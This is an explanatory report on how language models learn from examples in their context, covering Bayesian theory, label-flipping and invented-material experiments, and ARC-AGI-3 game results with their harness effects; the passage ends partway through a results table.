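A transformer that can learn in context won't necessarily do so, because it may be easier to memorise the training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used Omniglot to find out when a transformer learns in context and when it memorises. They showed a transformer eight characters with their labels and asked for the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either store the labels in its weights or look for the same character among the eight. They then tested it on characters it had never seen, assigning two familiar labels to them at random in each sequence, so that it could only work out the right label from the context.

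In-context learning appeared when the data met two conditions together. The data had to be bursty, meaning that a character which appeared once in a sequence tended to appear there several times, and it had to contain many different characters, each of them rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and raising it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping images improved it further. In-context learning also improved when a character's label changed from one sequence to another, or when the drawings of a character varied more.

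Ordinary text has all these properties. A rare surname may occur ten times in one article and then not again for millions of words, and "bank" means different things in different documents. A model can't rely on its weights for a name it has rarely seen, so it has to use the article.

The same changes made the network worse at remembering its training labels. Chan and her co-authors got both abilities by making a few characters very common and most rare. The network then stored the common characters in its weights and used the context for new ones. The best results came when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common appeared a tenth as often as the most common. Words in natural languages follow roughly this pattern.

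They also tried recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, which never did better than chance on new characters. That result may be specific to this task, since Xie and colleagues found that recurrent networks learned in context from artificial text, and Genewein and colleagues used them successfully on coin flips.

More training doesn't always improve in-context learning. In some of the runs by Chan and colleagues, the network learned in context at first and later relied more on memory. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds a related shift in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, where a predictor that adapts to the context gives way to one specialised in the training tasks as the amount of data grows. For a company that buys training environments, this suggests that a greater variety of tasks may improve adaptability more than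 further practice on the same ones.

### How many examples a rule needs

Bayes' rule also gives a rough idea of how many examples a learner needs. Suppose the accounts assistant has to learn which payments need a second signature, from examples marked yes or no. Before the first example, it gives the correct rule a probability p, and all the wrong rules together 1 − p. Assume that each example rules out any particular wrong rule with probability one half, because a wrong rule would give the right answer half the time by luck. After n examples, the wrong rules that remain have a combined weight of about (1 − p)/2ⁿ, while the correct rule still has p. The two are equal when

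n = log₂((1 − p)/p)

| Prior probability of the correct rule | Examples needed for even odds | Probability after 3 examples | Probability after 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 53% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 0.0008% | 51% |
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 |

After three examples, the assistant would seem to learn the first rule quickly and the third not at all, though it uses the same procedure for both. The calculation also shows why learning can look sudden. If the correct rule has a prior probability of one in a million, it is still very unlikely after 10 examples, reaches even odds at 20, and is about a thousand times more likely than all its rivals combined at 30.

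Ortega and colleagues give a related result for prediction in general. The ideal learner loses at most log₂(1/p) bits in total compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, however long the sequence, where p is the task's prior probability. This is 3 bits for a prior of one in eight and about 20 for one in a million. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a similar bound in which the average error is at most log(N)/t, where N is the number of components in the mixture and t is the length of the context. Because of the logarithm, training on a thousand times as many tasks adds only about ten bits to the evidence needed to tell them apart.

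Ortega and his co-authors also show how much the prior matters by asking which number follows 1, 2, 3, 4. The answer could be 29, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 29 for t = 1 to 5. Almost everyone answers 5, because the simpler rule seemed far more plausible to them before they saw any numbers. People rely on such expectations constantly, such as when they start an unfamiliar video game.

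In the accounts office, a model trained on text about construction accounting probably assigns a fairly high probability to a firm charging timber to the site that uses it, so it may need only two or three corrections to learn that rule. It might need dozens of corrections if the firm exempted invoices that arrive on a Tuesday. Five timber invoices from the same supplier can't show whether the rule covers all timber or everything from that supplier, so four of them may add almost nothing. A sentence that states the rule can replace all the examples.

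Real models seem to need more examples than the ideal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The formula predicted the models' behaviour closely, including sudden learning, but only if each example added less evidence than the one before. As an illustration, if the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, a model would need about 400 examples instead of 20 to learn a rule with a prior of one in a million, but about eight to learn a rule with a prior of one in eight.

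So learning from a few examples depends on which rules training has already made plausible to the model. In these terms, Amodei expects broad training to give most workplace rules a reasonable prior. Sutskever thinks current training makes too few of them plausible, and Sutton and Javed doubt that any advance training could cover enough of them.

### Tasks outside the training mixture

If a model's prior gives a rule a probability of exactly zero, the model can't learn that rule from any number of examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, makes the general point that in-context learning can be very efficient on familiar task families but inherits the assumptions in the training mixture.

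Tasks outside the mixture are harder to identify, because a new task can still belong to a familiar family. For an assistant trained on the accounts of 500 building firms, another building firm's accounts would belong to a familiar family, but a shipping insurer's might not. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) notes that theories often cover only new tasks from familiar families, and derives a limit on how much the error can change on tasks from unfamiliar ones. It also cites evidence that models may appear to succeed on unfamiliar tasks because those tasks share a structure with training tasks.

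Genewein and colleagues constructed a task that prompting could not fully solve. They took a network trained on coins of every bias and tried to adapt it to just two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. A prompt for this network is a sequence of flips. Mostly heads leads it to predict flips from the 80% coin, mostly tails from the 20% coin, and an even mixture from a fair coin, which isn't one of the two. No sequence of flips can convey that the coin must be one of those two. Optimised prompts made of arbitrary numbers, which needn't correspond to any flips, didn't fully solve the problem either, but changing the network's weights did.

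This is the clearest theoretical argument that some learning needs weight updates. It is uncertain how well it applies to language models, because an office manager can tell the model that there are two possibilities, and the model can combine familiar ideas into a rule it has never seen. Ortega and colleagues describe an idealised scheme in which every possible computer program has a prior probability that halves with each additional bit of length. No computable rule then has a prior of zero, and a rule that takes 20 bits to write down needs about 20 examples to learn. Nobody knows how close a frontier model comes to this. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as truly new for a model whose training mixture is known only indirectly.

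Context length adds a practical limit. Suppose the accounts office has 1,000 independent rules and each invoice takes up 200 tokens. If each rule needs 20 examples of its own, the assistant has to read 4 million tokens, four times what a million-token context can hold. If each rule needs only three, the total is 600,000 tokens, which fits. Better priors therefore also let the assistant learn more rules from a context of fixed length.

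### Several tasks in one prompt

A prompt of that size would contain many different tasks, and these can interfere with each other. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed what happens when a prompt presents several tasks in a row, with M examples of each. Their tasks are regression problems, in which a set of numbers w determines the correct answers, and their model is a single layer of simplified attention. This layer can't separate the tasks, so it averages over them. With long prompts and inputs of the simplest kind, its error on task t includes the term

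‖(w₁ + … + wₜ)/t − wₜ‖²

which is the squared distance between the average of the tasks so far and the current one. For example, if the answer to the first task is always x and the answer to the second is always −x, the average is zero. The model then predicts zero for the second task, however many examples it has. More examples reduce the random error but leave this part unchanged. If the tasks are alike, the term is small and the earlier examples help.

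The paper also claims that a model forgets more when later tasks resemble the earlier one. This seems to conflict with the paper's own formula, which gives almost no forgetting when prompts are long and all the tasks are identical.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Within one prompt, the model first judged whether sentences were positive or negative, then sorted news stories into four topics. With one example of each task, accuracy on the news stories was 58%, against 74% without the earlier task. With 19 examples of each, the difference disappeared. The loss on the earlier task was larger and remained with 19 examples. When the model had to judge another sentence at the end of the prompt, its accuracy fell from 93% to 47% with one example per task, and from 92% to 54% with 19. Guessing would give about 50%. The model failed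 to use the earlier examples properly even though they were still in its context.

Results from one small model and two tasks can't show how serious this effect is for frontier models, but the effect is relevant to any assistant that keeps corrections about invoices, rent and payroll in one long context. It may also depend on training. The networks in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) were trained on sequences that switched between sources without warning, and Genewein and colleagues count them among the networks that came close to the Bayesian ideal. The simplified layer in the interference theory was not trained on such sequences. A model trained on many prompts with several tasks might learn to keep the tasks apart. A harness could also avoid part of the problem by loading only the notes for the current job.

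### What the theorems assume

The Bayesian results hold only if some setting of the network's weights produces the ideal predictions and training finds that setting, as *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* explains. Researchers can check both conditions for coin flips by calculating the ideal predictions and comparing them with the network's. They can't do this for a frontier model, because nobody can write down the mixture of tasks behind trillions of words of text. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) wrote that in-context learning still lacked a general model and a rigorous theory.

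Frontier models also differ from the models in these theorems. After pretraining, they go through reinforcement learning, which trains them to get high scores and may change which rules a model treats as plausible. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can list possible rules and check each against the examples. They can also look up information or get it from a colleague. The theorems cover none of these differences, any of which could reduce the number of examples a model needs.

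Genewein and colleagues argue that better models should come closer to the Bayesian ideal. But even a perfect predictor would be ideal only for its own training mixture, and it would start each new context with the same prior. These theories therefore explain how a model could learn the timber rule in a morning, but not how it could remember the rule until spring.

No one can look up the prior a model assigns to a rule. If an assistant still gets payments wrong after 20 corrections, it may have given the rule a low prior, the corrections may have been uninformative, or the model may fall well short of ideal Bayesian inference. Researchers have to separate these explanations by experiment, for instance by changing the labels in a prompt and checking whether the model's answers follow the examples or its prior.

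## Experiments with examples given in the prompt

When an assistant codes an invoice correctly after seeing five corrected ones, it may have learned a new rule from them, or it may only have identified which of many familiar rules the office follows. In the Bayesian account, these differ only in degree, because a rule can have any prior probability. The difference still matters in practice, because a model that can only select familiar rules will fail in an office with unusual rules. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by giving models examples with wrong answers, using far more examples, and inventing material that could not have been in their training data.

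### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 with only a description of each task, with one example, and with as many examples as fitted into its 2,048-token context, usually between 10 and 100. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. On three-digit addition, accuracy rose from 34% without examples to 80% with them. On trivia questions it rose only from 64% to 71%, as one would expect if examples can't supply missing facts. When the task was to remove stray punctuation from between the letters of a word, examples raised accuracy from 8% to 67%. But GPT-3 almost never spelled a reversed word forwards, however many examples it had.

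Brown and co-authors searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17, so GPT-3 wasn't simply repeating memorised answers. But it may have learned to add during pretraining and needed the examples mainly to identify the task. Brown and co-authors left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from scratch or identifying ones it had already learned.

### Random and reversed labels

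In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models need the examples in a prompt to be labeled correctly. They gave six models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples of each task, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. It fell further when they replaced the example sentences with unrelated text, or the labels with random English words. The models seemed to pick up the kind of text and the set of possible answers from the examples, but not how to match texts to answers, which they must have learned in pretraining.

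With two possible labels, however, a random label is right half the time, so random labels don't consistently support a different rule, as reversed labels do. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023) marked every positive example "negative" and every negative one "positive", then scored the models' answers against the true labels. Small models' scores changed little. The accuracy of code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it followed the examples instead of what it already knew about the words' meanings. Large models also did better than small ones when the labels were arbitrary words, such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings could be learned only from the examples.

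The two studies are therefore more consistent than they seem. Models rely on prior knowledge when the examples are uninformative, and larger models can override that knowledge when the examples consistently contradict it. Wei and his co-authors also found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at overriding prior knowledge. This could be a problem for the accounts assistant, which was probably trained on many texts about charging materials to the purchasing department.

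### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's context was too short to test whether more examples would help. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. On a test of sentiment in financial news, the model did badly when it saw only a few examples with reversed or meaningless labels, but with enough of them it came close to its accuracy with normal labels. In translation from English to Kurdish, which the model already partly knew, going from one example to 997 improved the score by only about 4.5%.

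"Many-Shot In-Context Learning" also tested an artificial task on which pretraining gives almost no help. The model saw a string of 20 binary digits and had to report, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The prompts gave examples of inputs and outputs without stating the rule. Accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 examples, by which point the model did better than a small network trained from scratch on 20 times as many. This is good evidence that examples in a prompt can teach a model a mapping, but a person would probably guess the rule after a few examples.

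### Kalamang

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun, Visser and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. Tanzer studied the same material to provide a human score. chrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the sequences of letters it shares with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while Tanzer scored 51.6 and 57.0. Claude 2's context was too short for the whole book, so it worked from selected passages.

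In 2024 Google put the entire Kalamang grammar book into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model scored about 5.5 for translating into Kalamang, compared with 5.6 for a human learner, and about 4 for translating into English, compared with the human's 5.5. Without the book, it scored close to zero. The human learner, who was not a native speaker, gave all the ratings, so the near tie in translating into Kalamang is less certain.

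*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the book's explanations separately from its example sentences. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The paper found no evidence that the models made effective use of the explanations when translating, although grammatical information did help with tasks such as judging whether a sentence was well formed. Many people had taken the earlier result as proof that a model can learn a language by reading its grammar, but the models had learned to translate mostly from the examples in their context.

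### The same facts in the context and in the weights

An accounts office could put its records into the assistant's context or fine-tune the model on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same invented facts, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed *A Journey Through Time*. For half of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test was to pick the right name given the description. With all the facts in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it chose the names of other celebrities, which had come after the descriptions in training. Similarly, an office assistant fine-tuned on "Harlow Timber supplies the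 Mill Road site" might fail to say who supplies Mill Road.

The largest test used 2,200 short articles containing facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, if gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, the model should infer that gruds are rony. The model did better on inferences like this, and on reversed facts, when the articles were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. This was true even though the prompt held only an eighth of the articles at a time, a limit used because longer contexts caused interference.

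Both methods had weaknesses:

- When the articles gave only one fact about a category, namely the larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer the rest by either method.
- Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the model much worse at using the facts in its context.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some tests, including chains of inference.
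- Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts when other facts in the articles supported the same conclusion.

The researchers also tested the model on a made-up mathematical procedure, a distorted version of differentiation. With only a few examples, the model did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. But adding more examples to the context hardly helped, while the fine-tuned model kept improving as the training set grew.

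Lampinen and colleagues removed much of fine-tuning's disadvantage by having the model read the facts in its context and write out what followed from them, including the reversed versions, then adding these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than giving the model the original facts in context. This suggests that the weights could store the facts, but that training on a sentence doesn't make its consequences available. The experiments used only Gemini 1.5 models, which don't write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

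### Invented laws, manuals and data

Most work depends on documents as well as examples. For *CL-bench* (February 2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts containing new knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language or measurements from an experiment. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. An answer to one of the 1,899 tasks counts as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 16.6 items on average. Without the context, the model they tried solved under 1% of the tasks, which confirms that the answers weren't already in its weights.

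When given the context, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. One task was to arrange an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods using a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro found that the command wasn't in the manual and refused to use it. But its alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, as well as the drone's number and the destination, so it failed the task.

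These scores understate the models' understanding, because a model must meet every item on a task's checklist to solve it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual items but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. It missed exactly one item on 281 tasks, so its score would have been about 37% if graders had allowed a single miss. If it met each item independently, it would need to meet about 96% of them to solve half the tasks.

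Three-quarters of the items in those 281 near misses concerned local requirements rather than facts. In one type of task, for example, the model has to find a gap in a log and record it with a flag whose exact wording appears somewhere in a 40,000-token context. GPT-5.1 could usually find such requirements when asked. Zhong and colleagues had it list them first, then write a draft, check the draft against the list and correct it. The model never saw the official checklists, but its lists covered 94.4% of the local requirements on them, and GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.14%. Twelve other methods, most of which search the context or have the model check its own work, raised the score by less than one point or lowered it.

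| Published | Model and setting | Tasks solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 23.7% | Dou and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 21.1% | Dou and colleagues |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 18.1% | Dou and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1, medium effort | 22.55% | Zhong and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1, medium effort, lists requirements first | 28.14% | Zhong and colleagues |
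| July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, lists requirements first | 22.31% | Zhong and colleagues |

These scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader and found that it agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and every model scored below 7%. GPT-5.4 got 3.73%, which the paper attributes mainly to formatting errors and possibly to strict grading. This score doesn't show a decline from GPT-5.1's 23.7%. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series, so the table describes an older generation of models.

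Versions with images produce similar results. On the 102 tasks in *MMCL-Bench* (2026), models often follow most of a visual manual but miss one step or coordinate. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 on *CLBench-V*, which has 3,443 questions.

The models did worst when they had to work out a rule for themselves. They solved an average of 11.8% of tasks that required finding laws in data or predicting a simulated system, about six percentage points lower than on tasks whose context stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that required applying invented regulations but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Context length may explain part of the difference, since the data tasks have the longest contexts and every model did worse as contexts grew. The results still suggest that a model could struggle in the accounts office, where it would have to work out unwritten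 rules.

### Working out a map and using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied why a model might fail to use something it has learned. They placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid but didn't show the grid to the model. The prompt listed the words in the order of a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring square, followed by pairs of words related by a rule, such as "two squares further along". The model then had to complete another pair, which required reconstructing the grid from the walk and the rule from the pairs.

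In open models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, the internal representations of neighbouring words moved closer together as the walk went on, until they reflected the layout of the grid. Yet the models completed at most about 40% of the pairs. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some completed over 75%. So they could learn the rule from the pairs but made little use of the layout they had represented. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

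*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima et al., September 2026) showed that examples can partly close this gap. Each example was a whole solved problem, with its own walk, pairs and answer. The words, all names of fruit, changed places from one problem to the next, so the model couldn't copy an earlier answer. In nine models, six of them open, accuracy rose with the number of solved problems. In three of the open models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, it also rose when the examples used grids of a different shape. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 solved problems in the prompt, even with its reasoning turned off.

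Some of this improvement came from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, each fruit belongs to only one pair. The six pairs in the question and the fruit it asks about rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, so a model that learns to eliminate them can guess correctly a third of the time. To measure the shortcut's effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroyed the map but left the shortcut. Small Qwen models did almost as well as before, so elimination explains much of their gain. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse, so they must also have used the map.

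Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the answers in the examples with random fruits. It did not in the experiments by Min and colleagues, where the models already knew how to judge a sentence. The map inside the Qwen models was as easy to detect without solved examples as with them, but erasing it generally did more harm, relative to erasing unrelated information, when the prompt contained solved examples. The examples therefore seem to have taught the models to use a map they were already forming.

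This resembles meta-learning inside a single prompt. The accounts assistant might learn an unfamiliar firm's rules better if its context first showed how someone had worked out the rules of several other firms, but somebody would have to supply those solved cases. The evidence outside the grid task is weaker. Similar examples helped open models to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and to choose actions on unfamiliar websites. They also helped on ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, but models were scored on the share of squares they got right, and a model could score over 50% by copying the puzzle's input.

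### Chollet's retrieval objection

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in his 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* that a language model stores millions of small programs and that a prompt works like a search query. On this view, examples help the model find the right program, or a blend of nearby ones, but the model can't write a new program for a problem unlike any it has seen. The random-label results fit this view well, as did the ARC scores of the time, when chatbots did very badly on puzzles that most people find easy.

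The results on invented material rule out the simplest version of the objection, that models only recall what they have memorised. No model had read the laws of Dou's fictional country, and the fruits on Matsutani's grids were arranged randomly. Chollet also changed his assessment in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, although it had trained on public puzzles of the same type.

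A more careful version of the objection is that models apply stored procedures to new content. Dou and colleagues accept something close to this, since they describe the knowledge in their contexts as new and the reasoning as already in the model. But the same is true of people. A clerk who learns the timber rule already knows what an invoice, a supplier and an exception are. The objection matters only if there are useful rules that people can assemble from familiar parts but models can't. The low scores on finding laws in data make this plausible for the models of early 2026, though GPT-6.1-Terra's result on the grids shows that such a limit can change quickly.

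A model can also succeed at an unfamiliar task without learning it the way a person would. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six programming agents on 80 problems in each of four unfamiliar languages. The agents adapted through metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce other programs. An employer may not care how the agents adapted as long as the code works.

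### What a single prompt leaves out

In almost all of these experiments, the learning ends with the answer. GPT-6.1-Terra would need the 32 solved problems again for the next question.

The researchers also chose which examples the model saw. A good clerk who had seen five similar timber invoices would ask about a brick invoice next, or try processing one and see whether it was sent back. A fixed prompt can't measure this skill of seeking out useful information. Chollet's later benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests it by making the player explore.

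Finally, each example comes with its answer. In *CL-bench*, about half of the tasks depend on earlier ones, but the later tasks use standard solutions to the earlier ones, so a model doesn't have to find and fix its own mistakes. At work, the answer may arrive late or not at all. If the assistant pays for scaffolding monthly and the firm loses its discount, the higher price may appear on an invoice weeks later, and the invoice won't show which payment caused it.

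## Tests on unfamiliar games, with human comparisons

In a new game, the player has to decide what to try and work out the rules from what happens. Researchers can count every attempt and give the same game to people who have never seen it. If the game is very recent or few people have written about it, a model is unlikely to have memorised how to win.

A good score on a first attempt still doesn't show how much the player learned, because some players, whether people or models, start with more useful knowledge than others.

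### What people bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. The researchers built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers then redrew the game to hide what things were, without changing the shortest route to the door, and gave each version to 120 new people.

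| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textured background that hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the monster | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
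| Coloured blocks everywhere, most of which do nothing | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When objects appeared as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But general expectations mattered more than knowing what a key is for. People slowed down most when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike. With every cue hidden, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

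Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. It needed about 4 million key presses to finish a smaller version of the game, while people finished a similar small game in about 3,000. Hiding most of the cues made no significant difference to the program. In the Bayesian terms of the theory section, people had assigned the right rules a high prior probability because of the pictures.

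Much, though perhaps not all, of the human advantage therefore comes from earlier learning. At the pace people played the small game, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 key presses, still far fewer than 4 million. But even then, the players knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards elsewhere on the screen. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

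### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its games rely on the general expectations that helped Dubey's players, but on few of the specific ones. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers could use objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals, but not letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

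On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the moves do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Of the 135 games, anyone can play 25, the foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and it keeps the other 55 for its annual competition.

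The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. If h is the human number of actions for a level and a is the player's number, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A player that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper describes the maximum level score as 115%, although the formula as printed allows 132%.)

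Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the player completes the first k, the game score is

E = min( (1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + … + n) )

where unfinished levels score zero. The final result is the average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels. A player that finishes the first three at human speed scores 6/15, or 40%, while a player that finishes all five with twice as many actions as a person scores only 25%. The formula thus rewards fast learning over eventual success.

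To set the human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. The human action count for a level is roughly the median among only those who completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

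### Scores below 1%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four models tested. A model could get this score by finishing only the first of five levels in every game, using almost four times as many actions as a person.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares 160 recorded games with the correct strategies. Staff used AI agents to make the comparisons, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out why it mattered. In one game, Opus saw that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, much as Dubey's players assumed the princess was the goal.

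In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions without learning the rule that the level was meant to teach. It misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character, but could still pass the level despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

### The effect of retained reasoning

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This surprised OpenAI's researchers because the model had beaten much longer games, and they looked at what it could remember between moves (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026).

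The model reasons privately before each move. The foundation's harness discarded this reasoning after every action, leaving the model with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens at one character per cell.

OpenAI's researchers kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but it also uses these general settings in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted them as fair for this reason and objected only to harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. The headline's comparison is less fair, because Opus 5 scored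 30.2% on the semi-private games.

The foundation now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the company's own tools for managing context, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both from September 2026:

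| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported figures of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at different effort levels. At maximum effort, the harness changed the score by 36 percentage points. The foundation runs each test only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

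Keeping hidden reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 61 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. A fuller record of the game and better summaries of it probably helped as well.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. This is strong evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights always needs more trials than a person to learn something new. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

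Astra's notes show part of how it learned: it invented a shorthand for each game to record which cells worked as controls, how long each moving part was, and which changes to make in which order. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen. The human testers had neither a notepad nor a computer to program, so the foundation treats the coding test as a measure of the model and its tools together.

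### The harness behind each score

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for several other models. The list doesn't identify the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December, gives separate figures for some of the same models.

| Model | Date on the list | Score on the list | Standard | Provider Adapter |
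|---|---|---|---|---|
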